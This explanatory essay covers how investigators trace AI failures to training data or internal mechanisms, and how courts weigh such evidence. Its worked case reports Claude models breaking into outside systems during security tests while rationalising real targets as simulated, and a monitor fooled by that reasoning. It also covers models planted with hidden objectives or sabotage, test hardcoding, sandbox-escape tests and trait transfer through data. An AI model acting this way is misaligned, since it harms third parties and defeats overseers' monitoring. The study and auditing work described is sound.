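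Training data can pass on a trait that no reader could find in it. In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences to remove anything but numbers and fine-tuned a second model on them. That model then named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models started from different base models, so the numbers worked by shifting the second model's weights towards those of the near-identical model that wrote them, not through a hidden meaning that a reader could decode.

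Suppose the clinic's supplier used an earlier version of the assistant to write practice dialogues about appointments. If that version already carried numbers over from milligrams, the dialogues might in principle have passed on the habit without mentioning any medicine. No known study has shown this for dosing errors. The investigator could test it by retraining the assistant on dialogues written by an unrelated model, but only if the supplier recorded which model wrote the data.

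A disposition can also come from so many examples that removing any one of them changes almost nothing. Suppose the regression above had ten training examples that give 6 mL for 6 mg, rather than one, alongside the four correct ones. The model would now predict 3.42 mL for a 5 mg prescription. Removing any one of the ten lowers this by only 0.06 mL, and these separate effects add up to 0.60 mL. Removing all ten together lowers it by 2.92 mL, to the correct 0.50 mL. An investigator who removed the examples one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered much.

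Nautiyal describes a 2026 study by Blank and colleagues, who found that sycophancy, the habit of agreeing too readily with users, was spread across a whole set of preference pairs, and that probe-based ranking couldn't remove it without discarding much of the data. A developer could still show by retraining that the dataset as a whole caused the behaviour, but the question of which example taught it may have no useful answer.

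### What retraining can prove, and who can do it

Retraining can show that a particular change to the data affects how often the model makes an error under a particular training procedure. Suppose the developer trains five models with the suspect data and five without it, and each model trained without it makes fewer overdose errors than every model trained with it. If the data made no difference, the chance of this result would be 1 in 252. With three models in each group, it would be 1 in 20.

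The result links a group of examples to how often the model shows the habit. It doesn't show how the examples produced the habit or rule out that other data would have taught the same thing. It also doesn't show what would have happened to this patient, though the investigator can get closer to an answer by replaying the conversation on each retrained model with the recorded random numbers. If nine out of ten models trained without the data then give the right dose, the data probably made the difference.

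Outsiders can rarely run any of this, because it takes the training data, the code and settings, a checkpoint from just before the suspect stage, and enough computing power. Xiao and Aranguri used OLMo 2 because they consider the OLMo family the only recent, competitive open models whose developers publish the data, code, settings and checkpoints. A research group can afford to repeat one stage of post-training on a 7-billion-parameter model, but repeating the pretraining of a large commercial model, where a habit like carrying numbers across may well have begun, would be far too expensive for one investigation.

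Even a developer with full access can fail to trace a model's behavior to its training data. Anthropic found malformed training dialogues that could explain why Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, but it has not determined what in training led to its 2026 cyber incidents.

A court or regulator could ask the developer to do the retraining, but the developer has an interest in the result. An independent expert should therefore choose the data to remove, the number of runs and the test prompts before any training starts, and the developer should deposit hashes of the datasets and the finished models. If the developer refuses, the investigator could run the test on a smaller open model. A positive result there would show that a model can learn the habit from this kind of data, but not that the clinic's assistant did.

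## A worked case: Anthropic's assessment of its 2026 cyber incidents

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. Anthropic had evidence that outside investigators usually lack, including the models' weights, the transcripts and the training data. Even so, it published an explanation in July and withdrew part of it in September.

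### The four incidents

The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice target and retrieve hidden text. The testing company Irregular built all four exercises, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error left the connection open. No prompt listed the systems a model was allowed to attack. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking. The table draws on Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026.

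| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used one system's leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Its time ran out |
| An internal research model | Lost its practice target, which shut down automatically after 24 hours, and broke into an unrelated company's system | It recognised a real company's name and stopped |
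| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Mistook a real company for a fictional one with a nearly identical name, and copied and altered its user records | The company's system stopped responding |
| An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally cut off its own target, tried eight times to quit, and then broke into an outsider's machine | It used up its token limit |

### Searching the transcripts

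On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and on 30 July it reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The search relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while gathering files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The missed transcripts included the Opus 4.6 incident from January.

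Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but nothing else as severe.

Finding four known incidents is a weak test of Anthropic's search. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the company already knew what these four looked like. Anthropic could have measured the miss rate better by adding transcripts of invented break-ins to the set it searched.

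### Did the models believe they were in a simulation?

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. The models had regularly called the internet a simulation in their chains of thought, so the company said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the exercise.

The September assessment instead describes biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing the task even when that could cause harm. Anthropic reached this view by rereading the reasoning and then testing it in several ways.

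At action 81 of its run, Mythos 5 wrote that a website's bot protection looked like the real internet. At action 82 it wrote that uploading the package to the real internet would be wrong, then concluded that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. To test whether the model could recognise the evidence, the researchers showed each piece of tool output from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly treated only 1% as signs of a real system. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

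The two figures are not quite comparable, because the researchers asked the copies the question directly and nobody had asked the original model. But even when the original model took a position in its reasoning, it called the evidence real only about 1.5% of the time. A more serious problem is that the original model, unlike the copies, had read a prompt saying it had no internet access, which was a legitimate reason to expect a simulation. Researchers could separate the effect of this false information from the effect of bias by also showing the copies the prompt, but none of the original model's later reasoning.

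The internal research model used about 50,000 tokens of reasoning to investigate whether its environment was real. It judged that 31% of what it found was evidence of the real internet, while a separate copy judged that 66% was. When the researchers reran this part of the transcript, the model concluded in 75% of the reruns that it was in a simulation, so the original mistake was not a chance result.

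A model's reasoning can also mislead whoever reads it. Anthropic ran one of its automated monitors, which uses Claude Opus 4.8 to look for sabotage and unusually reckless actions, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because the reasoning persuaded it that nothing real was at stake, but it flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. The Claude model that reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts might have the same weakness.

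### Questioning the models

The researchers also cut each transcript off at various points, inserted a question from a human and sampled the model's reply. They asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of replies that acknowledged this peaked at about 88%, shortly after the model committed to publishing the package. It fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package at around action 1,400.

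The way the researchers asked also affected the answers. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of replies to an ordinary question and in 27% when the researchers described the reply as a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

Opus 4.7 said its target was a real company in 89% of replies, and that it was authorised to access the system in 75%. The researchers then asked who had given that authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system. In every reply, the model conceded that it had no permission. This doesn't show that the model knew so during the attack, because the follow-up strongly suggested the answer.

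Like the dosage assistant's apology, an admission of bias can come from the transcript alone. The internal research model admitted at least some bias in every reply after the researchers described its uneven treatment of the evidence. But when the researchers continued the same transcripts with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, newer models that had played no part in the incidents, those models also admitted bias nearly every time.

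### Rerunning the transcripts with edited evidence

If a model attacked because it thought its target was simulated, evidence that the target was real should have made it stop more often. The researchers tested this by editing the transcript and resampling from points near the harmful actions.

| Model | Edit | Reruns that acted outside the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
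| | Signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| | A line saying outright that the host was live on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| | A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| | A notice on the company's system denying access | 23% |
| | A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Internal research model | None | 94.5% |
| | A fictional company name in place of the real one | 100% |
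| | A neutral sentence inserted into its reasoning | 86% |
| | A sentence in its reasoning saying that the target was real | 0% |

For Mythos 5, signs of a real internet raised the share of reruns in which the model mentioned that the internet might be real from about 11% to 88%, but its actions barely changed. This is strong evidence against the simple July explanation. The belief still mattered, because the explicit statement stopped the original plan. In 22% of those reruns, the model instead looked for a simulated way to publish the package. The results fit a model that continues as long as it can describe its target as a simulation.

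Opus 4.7 had already accepted that the company was real, and it ignored evidence of this but responded to evidence about permission. Both models attacked outsiders in similar exercises, but a developer would have to correct a different fault in each.

The internal research model's decision to stop, which looked reassuring in July, turned out to be mostly luck. When the researchers reran the transcript from that decision and let the model take up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns. If each block of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have stopped within the next hundred actions about 43% of the time. If the decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

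The neutral sentence did not indicate whether the target was real, yet it raised the stopping rate from 5.5% to 14%. Part of the effect of any inserted sentence may therefore come from the interruption itself.

The researchers also tested whether Mythos 5 was continuing simply because it had already started. They inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came last in its input, 55% of the time when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and 40% of the time when three turns followed. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects it contributed to the biased reasoning.

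Anthropic acknowledges that these experiments have limits. The edits cannot reproduce the original environment perfectly, and in the longer reruns another Claude model invented the tool outputs. Most of the original transcript stays in place, so a rerun may continue bad behaviour that earlier actions had set up. Claude models graded the results, and people could check only some of the grades. Anthropic therefore has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single rate.

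To avoid relying on old transcripts, Anthropic also built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had stated that at least part of the situation was fake. Because the exercises were in fact simulated, they can't show how often the models would wrongly believe this on the real internet.

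### What the activations added

Anthropic used two interpretability tools to look for differences between what the models wrote and what their activations contained. The natural language autoencoder describes an activation in English. The template lens, or T-lens, scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word in a large collection of text. A high score for "perhaps" suggests that the model was in a state that often precedes "perhaps", even if it wrote something else.

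The researchers used the T-lens on sentences in which Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated. The model had written no hedging words, but words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored slightly high at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. If the control gives the background rate, about seven in ten of these scores would have appeared anyway. The difference may be real, but a slightly high score at any one token is almost no evidence about that moment in the run.

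They then used the autoencoder on the 234 actions in which the model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated. For 44 (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real. For example, the model wrote that it had reached a simulated payment page, while the description referred to a real one. They counted only cases where the surrounding text did not mention or question whether things were real, because otherwise the autoencoder might have been repeating the text.

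That control rules out one error but leaves others. Anthropic doesn't report how often the same signal appears when a model really is in a simulation, so there is no background rate to compare with the 19%. "Real" may sometimes mean only that a page loaded properly. The autoencoder's verbaliser also began as a copy of the model under study, and separate copies of Mythos 5 judged most of the evidence to be real. Some descriptions may therefore reflect the verbaliser's own interpretation of the evidence, which would be weak evidence about any doubts in the original run.

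The researchers also examined 2,430 replies in which Mythos 5 told them that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated. They ran the autoencoder five times on each reply and counted a reply only if at least ten of its tokens showed signs of rationalisation in three or more runs. Of the 2,430 replies, 103 (4%) met this threshold. In one description, the model was "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out a harmless reading, which is that the description may simply summarise the model's written argument that its situation was simulated.

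For the internal research model, the autoencoder showed a consistent sign of rationalisation at one point in the transcript, after the model had established that its internet access was real but was still constructing reasons to continue. Neither tool showed hidden doubts or deliberately withheld uncertainty elsewhere in the model's reasoning.

The researchers also asked this model whether it would continue if it knew for certain its target was real. In 225 of 300 replies it said it would not, but in 210 of those it continued anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated. Ten of the 210 showed a stable sign of rationalisation. As a control, the researchers checked replies in which the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped, and found no reliable signal. Anthropic doesn't give the size of this group. If it consisted of the other 15 replies, a method that flagged 5%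 of replies at random would still have flagged none of them about half the time.

Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and says they "weakly" suggest a gap between the models' statements and their internal states. Natural language autoencoders can produce made-up descriptions, and the T-lens gives only a score for a single word, but the company treats agreement between the two as meaningful evidence that a concept was present in the activations. It gives the results some weight because they point the same way as Mythos 5's inconsistent answers to questions. However, the results come only from reading activations. Anthropic reports no experiment in which it changed an activation to test whether the hidden doubt, if there was one, affected what the model did.

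### Searching for a cause in training

Anthropic focused on biased reasoning in its search for a training cause, and found no single one. It ran 12 simulated scenarios five times on each of its models and had another model score the bias from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. Most older models averaged about 4.5 to 5.9, Mythos 5 about 4, Opus 5 about 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. Bias had therefore fallen over time, but this test doesn't explain why Mythos 5 was the worst model in the simulated exercises.

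The researchers next used another model to search the reinforcement-learning transcripts. It flagged mild biased reasoning in about 2% to 4% of training episodes, most often an argument that the tests would not check for a violation. If training had rewarded this habit, the rate should have risen, but for Mythos 5 it fell from 3.4% early in training to 2.0% late in training.

About 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes contained a closer match to the incident. In these, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts, such as guessing passwords, on the grounds that its environment was simulated. Many of these episodes came from flawed computer-use tasks in which the intended solution was unavailable. Because the environments really were simulated, Anthropic suggests that training may have biased its models towards assuming a simulation whenever they are uncertain. However, this behaviour also became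 less common during training.

The best evidence for a partial explanation comes from retraining. Anthropic had prepared a few training tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without them. It released the version trained without them because employees found it more usable and its safety scores were only slightly worse.

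After the incidents, Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint midway through reinforcement learning, using a larger set of such tasks. The average bias score fell from about 5.2 at the checkpoint to about 2.8 in the new model, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic now says that leaving the tasks out was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

The comparison shows that the extra tasks reduce biased reasoning, but it does not show what taught the model to reason that way. The released version also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions, so the missing tasks may not account for the whole difference. A lower score in simulated scenarios also does not show that the new model would have refrained from publishing the package.

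Later results have not settled the question. In November Anthropic published Siren, a test that leaves useful files and credentials just outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 misused them in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7% and four newer models in 0.6% to 1.6%, according to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*. The newer models also wrote more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers don't know whether the improvement comes from training or from the models suspecting a test. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that one of the researchers, Oscar O'Rahilly, said added training could be a main reason.

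### Which method changed the explanation

Anthropic began revising its account before the full assessment appeared. TechSpot reported that the company's post of 31 August already identified motivated reasoning and recklessness. In September the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It said it had made this error because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. A day later it corrected two factual errors, including a statement that the internal research model had entered several systems, when it had entered only one.

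The resampling and the test with separate copies of the model seem to have changed the explanation most. They showed that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence when shown it out of context, and that stronger evidence changed its words much more than its actions. Anthropic's findings of biased reasoning and recklessness would stand without the activation analysis. That analysis addresses the narrower question of whether Mythos 5's stated confidence was sincere, and the signals it found were faint and had few controls.

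Anthropic nonetheless says it trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is surprising, since the July explanation came from taking the chain of thought at face value.

Some outside experts still prefer an explanation closer to the July one. In CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, attributed the Opus 4.6 incident to a "fundamentally confused" model. The evidence fits that view better for Opus 4.6 than for Mythos 5, because the Opus checkpoint repeatedly tried to quit and never called the environment a simulation in its reasoning. But Anthropic has examined the Opus incident much less closely.

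### Outside checks

The closest thing to an outside check concerns a separate incident. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI found the model continued even after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people, and that it often justified this in its reasoning by treating them as simulated.

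Anthropic's own experiments on that transcript also support the momentum effect. When the researchers edited the model's notes before the attack began to warn of harm to real people, the share of reruns that started the attack fell from 83% to 13%, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of reruns, and in 5% when the researchers added explicit evidence that the people were real. But AISI ran the test in which the attack happened, so it also had an interest in how people explained it.

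METR agreed in September to investigate the four incidents independently. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, the initial term is eight weeks, and METR has access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings by the end of November 2026. Its November report on Anthropic is a separate study of AI research and development, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

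METR also published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they relied only on the August risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though it redacted nothing.

Anthropic has released the full Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check its reading of the chain of thought, but outsiders can't check the activation results without the weights.

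## Judging the evidence by the rules for expert testimony

Anthropic could publish one explanation in July and revise it in September, but a trial usually ends in a single verdict. US judges therefore examine an expert's methods before the jury hears the opinion. Suppose the patient in the dosage case sues the assistant's supplier in a US federal court, and the patient's expert wants to testify that the model carried the 5 over from milligrams. The supplier's lawyers will probably ask the judge to exclude that testimony.

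### Rule 702, Daubert and the proposed Rule 707

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the side offering an expert has to show that the expert's knowledge will help the jury, that the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data and comes from reliable principles and methods, and that the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. A December 2023 amendment made explicit that the judge must find it more likely than not that each requirement is met, because many judges had been leaving questions about the data and the application to the jury. The patient's expert has to convince the judge only that the opinion comes from a reliable method, reliably applied, not that the model carried the 5 over.

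Judges usually start with the factors that the Supreme Court listed in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* in 1993. According to *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022), a judge considers whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has gone through peer review, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientists widely accept it. No factor is decisive. In 1999 the Court extended the judge's duty to screen expert testimony to cover technical experts, which would include an engineer whose job is to trace model behavior. Some states still use the older *Frye* test, which depends only on general acceptance in the field.

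The new edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a guide for US judges, has a chapter on AI. In a 2026 post about that chapter, the litigator Nick Dellefave points out that before testing an AI system, someone must decide what to test, such as the algorithm, the training data or the whole system. The dosage expert has this problem with both the clinic's assistant and the tool that explains it, because a transcoder or a natural language autoencoder is also a trained model with its own errors. Testing the assistant does not measure the tool's accuracy.

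A separate proposal, Rule 707, covers machine output that a party offers without an expert. Under the text given in Harris (2026), *Who Cross-Examines the Algorithm?*, such output would have to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements unless it came from a simple scientific instrument. The rule was still a proposal in August 2026. It would apply if the patient's lawyer offered an autoencoder's English description of the activation before "5 mL" without an expert. If an expert presented the description, Rule 702 would apply, and the supplier could object, as the defendants in the *Mosaic* litigation do, that repeating a model's answers doesn't make someone an expert.

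### The same expert in an English or EU court

Judges normally decide English civil cases without a jury, so doubts about an expert's method tend to reduce the weight of the evidence rather than keep it out. The expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the side paying them. The UK Supreme Court said in 2016 that an expert's opinion must also draw on a reliable body of knowledge, so the supplier can object to a new technique on that ground. The criminal rules are stricter on paper. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Singh and Devi, 2026) states that expert evidence must be objective, unbiased and sufficiently reliable, and that a statutory code requires forensic laboratories to validate their methods.

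The EU has no common rule on expert evidence. In countries such as Germany and France, the court often appoints the expert and decides freely how much weight to give the opinion. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, may matter more to the patient than any rule about experts. Under the Directive, a court must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The supplier may rebut the presumption, so it could be the side that needs evidence from inside the model.

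### The nearest rulings

US courts have ruled on several kinds of forensic software, but a decision on interpretability or influence-based training-data attribution is hard to find. Afroze (2026), in *Governing Algorithmic Evidence*, discusses rulings on DNA software, face recognition and sentencing scores, but none on these methods. Afroze chose the cases to illustrate patterns, so this doesn't prove that no such ruling exists. Harris's ten categories of expert evidence from AI don't include explanations of a model's output. The copyright courts described earlier ruled on whether models had reproduced text and didn't examine why.

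The DNA cases are the closest guide. Programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele estimate how much more likely a mixed DNA sample would be if the suspect had contributed to it than if they had not. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), a federal appeals court reversed a decision to exclude STRmix evidence. Afroze criticises the court for not requiring separate error rates for different kinds of sample. Also in 2021, a New Jersey appeals court in *State v. Pickett* ordered TrueAllele's developer to show its source code to the defence under a protective order. Courts in California and Pennsylvania had earlier refused similar requests.

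Reading the code would not have been enough. As Abebe and colleagues explain, code reveals little about a program's accuracy unless someone also runs it. An opposing expert in the dosage case would also need to run the model and the tool that explains it. Abebe and colleagues mention a 2016 case in which two leading DNA programs reached different conclusions about the same sample. Courts have admitted the programs anyway, which suggests that disagreement between methods would not automatically exclude an attribution graph.

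### What the reviews of forensic science found

Two US reviews measured forensic methods against scientific standards. The National Academy of Sciences published the first in 2009, and the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) published the second in 2016.

PCAST required a method to have both foundational validity and validity as applied. A method has foundational validity if studies have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible by different examiners and accurate, with a measured error rate. It has validity as applied if the particular examiner can use it reliably, as shown by proficiency tests, and did so in the case. PCAST matched these to Rule 702's requirements that methods be reliable and reliably applied. For a method that depends on human judgement, PCAST accepted only "black-box" studies, in which many examiners decide many cases whose answers the researchers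 know.

| Evidence | 2009 review | 2016 review |
|---|---|---|
| Bite marks | No scientific basis for identifying one person to the exclusion of all others | Not valid, and unlikely to become so |
| Fingerprints | Procedure too loosely specified to count as validated; claims of zero error not credible | Valid, but the false-match rate could be as high as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according to another |
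| DNA | The only method rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person with high certainty | Valid for samples from one person and simple mixtures; software for complex mixtures valid only within a limited range |

Reading an attribution graph depends on judgement, because a person chooses the settings and names the features. PCAST's standard would therefore require a study in which many analysts explain many failures with known causes, and nobody appears to have published one.

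### Auditing games as proficiency tests

The closest substitute is an auditing game, in which researchers plant a fault in a model and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. In 2025 Anthropic ran one on the model described earlier, whose hidden objective was to exploit its scoring system. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of four human teams discovered the objective.

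Later studies mostly replaced the human teams with AI agents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an Anthropic agent held hundreds of probing conversations with each model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues had a human work with an agent to examine five models, three of which Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company openly. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests. They trained the models not to confess and compared 13 sets of tools. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives success rates for agents that replayed the hidden-objective game without access to the training data.

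| Study | Result |
|---|---|
| Hidden-objective game, human teams | 3 of 4 teams succeeded |
| *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* | 7 of 10 planted behaviours found |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 of 3 saboteurs identified; neither of 2 benign models flagged |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 35.5% of runs succeeded with chat alone, 58.0% with the best tool |
| Anthropic, hidden-objective game without training data | 12% to 15% with a natural language autoencoder, under 3% without |

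The best tools in *AuditBench* used a second model to write many varied prompts and collected the answers, without reading activations. SAEs gave little benefit overall, and steering the model towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because steered models admitted to faults they didn't have. Tools that read or changed activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by about 4 points on those trained most effectively against confessing. An accident investigator usually doesn't know how a fault got into the model, so can't tell which of these figures applies.

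Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the answers to tests. The SAE showed features related to competitive programming, but the agents asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. The error rate therefore depends on both the tool and its user, which is why PCAST wanted proficiency tests as well as studies of the method.

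The 12% to 15% result for natural language autoencoders also depends on how the researchers set up the game. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to grade the agents' reports, after adjusting its instructions until its grades matched two authors' judgements of 22 reports. They also added a clause crediting evidence from the model's internals, which the earlier grader had undervalued. That change was reasonable, but it was made by the people who built the tool. An autoencoder trained on a later layer never mentioned the hidden objective, though it often mentioned particular biases that the objective had produced. Anthropic calls the game a toy model and interprets the results cautiously.

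### What a success rate leaves out

These studies mostly measure how often investigators find a fault, while a court needs to know how often an investigator who names a cause is wrong. In *AuditBench*, an agent made ten guesses per run and succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour, a standard no judge would accept from an expert. If only one guess in each successful run was right, about 6% of all guesses were right even with the best tool.

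Suppose (with invented numbers) that an expert examines 100 failures with known causes, names the right cause in 58, names a wrong one in 20, and calls the other 22 inconclusive. The success rate is 58%, but the expert is wrong in 20 of the 78 cases where they name a cause, or 26%. That error rate matters more to a jury. PCAST excluded inconclusive examinations from fingerprint error rates for a similar reason. Likewise, a low success rate doesn't by itself discredit an autoencoder, because a tool that usually finds nothing could still be reliable when it does find something. However, the hidden-objective game included no clean model on which to check for false alarms.

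Small tests also say little about rare errors, as the blind analysts' decoys showed. If a method's true error rate is *p*, the chance of making no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

An expert who made no errors in 20 trials could still have a true error rate of about 14%, since the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139.

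| Trials | Errors | Highest true error rate consistent with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 78% |
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 20 | 1 | 22% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |

The first row matches Treutlein and colleagues' two benign models. Their auditors flagged neither, but a method that wrongly flagged three out of four benign models would still flag neither about 6% of the time. Matching the error-rate limit of 1 in 306 from the better of the two fingerprint studies would take more than 900 trials without an error. At an estimated two hours to read each attribution graph, those trials would take over 1,800 hours.

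The trials also have to be independent. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each set of tools 896 times, 16 times on each of 56 models, but the models covered only 14 behaviours and were all versions of one base model. Running an agent again on the same model, like asking a fingerprint examiner to look at the same print again, shows whether the agent is consistent but adds little evidence about how it would do on a different fault.

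### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that they trained their models narrowly to show one behaviour, and that this changes a small part of a model's representations in ways people can read. A fault that emerged from thousands of scattered documents may not change the model in such a readable way. But the researchers also trained their models to hide their faults, which nobody does to a medical assistant, so some natural faults may be easier to find than planted ones.

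In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) describe the closest published match to a dosing fault. They trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to make one of three biased medical choices, such as choosing a low dose when the patient was Asian. They kept 163 models that showed their bias reliably. For each one, they gave an AI agent ten examples of its biased answers and let the agent question the model. The agent found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. Steering towards honesty helped the agent find the racial bias but made it worse at finding the age bias.

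How the researchers trained the models also affected what the tools showed. A tool that translates activations into likely words showed more of the racial bias in models that kept more of their medical ability (correlation 0.49), but less of the gender bias in models that kept more of their ability to chat (−0.40). Because the correlations have opposite signs, no simple correction can account for how realistic a planted fault is. Wang and colleagues stress that these are only correlations, but the results suggest that an error rate from auditing games partly reflects how the test models were built.

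Few natural faults have confirmed explanations. Anthropic found training data that explained the Russian replies, and retraining OLMo 2 confirmed much of the explanation for its harmful answers. But researchers are more likely to publish investigations that succeeded, so these cases can't be used to estimate an error rate. By contrast, Anthropic's July account of its cyber incidents contained an error, which the company discovered only because it kept testing.

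In the dosage case, the decoy conversations with altered leaflets would be a better test, because they use the clinic's own assistant without retraining it. They would measure how well the expert detects a faulty input, but not how well the expert detects a habit learned in training. Abebe and colleagues propose that the opposing side choose the test inputs and the measure of performance. Under that proposal, the supplier could pick the conversations it thinks will expose the method's weaknesses.

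Even careful testers can accidentally reveal the answer. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), researchers planted flaws in medical prediction models and set their judging rules before training any of them. Before the first run, they reviewed the set-up and found that error messages from failed queries exposed the code that added the planted flaw. They also had to replace a planted flaw that had almost no effect on the model. Before relying on a success rate, a court should ask whether anyone made similar checks.

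### The five factors, method by method

| Method | Tested? | Peer reviewed? | Error rate known? | Standards? | Generally accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation readouts | Yes, but mostly for whether information is present, not whether the model used it | Probes and SAEs widely; the natural language autoencoder mainly by its developer | Measurable for a probe on fresh examples; unknown for an English description of a cause | None for validating a label | Probes yes; SAE labels disputed |
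| Attribution graphs | Partly; fidelity scores test the imitation, not the analyst's explanation | The main paper is on its developer's website; researchers have published later work at conferences | No; in related circuit analyses, changing the settings changed the explanation in 73.2% of pairs | Only software defaults | For suggesting explanations, not for proving them |
| Interventions | Yes; an opponent with the weights can repeat each one | Extensively | No general rate, but control edits can give one for the case | Published advice, nothing binding | Widely, as evidence of an effect inside the model; less so for trained directions |
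| Corpus search | Yes; anyone with the corpus can repeat it | Yes | Very low for whether the words are there; unknown for whether the document was the source | Clear for exact matches, none for near-duplicates | For finding text, not for proving cause |
| Influence functions | Sometimes, against retraining, with mixed results | Extensively | Varies widely with the behaviour; families of methods often disagree | None | As a research tool; disputed for blaming particular documents |

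Peer review counts for less when a method's developer does most of the testing. Abebe and colleagues cite a list of eight validation studies of TrueAllele, seven of them co-authored by the chief executive of the company that makes it. Much of the evidence on natural language autoencoders and attribution graphs comes from Anthropic, whose models would be under investigation in some cases.

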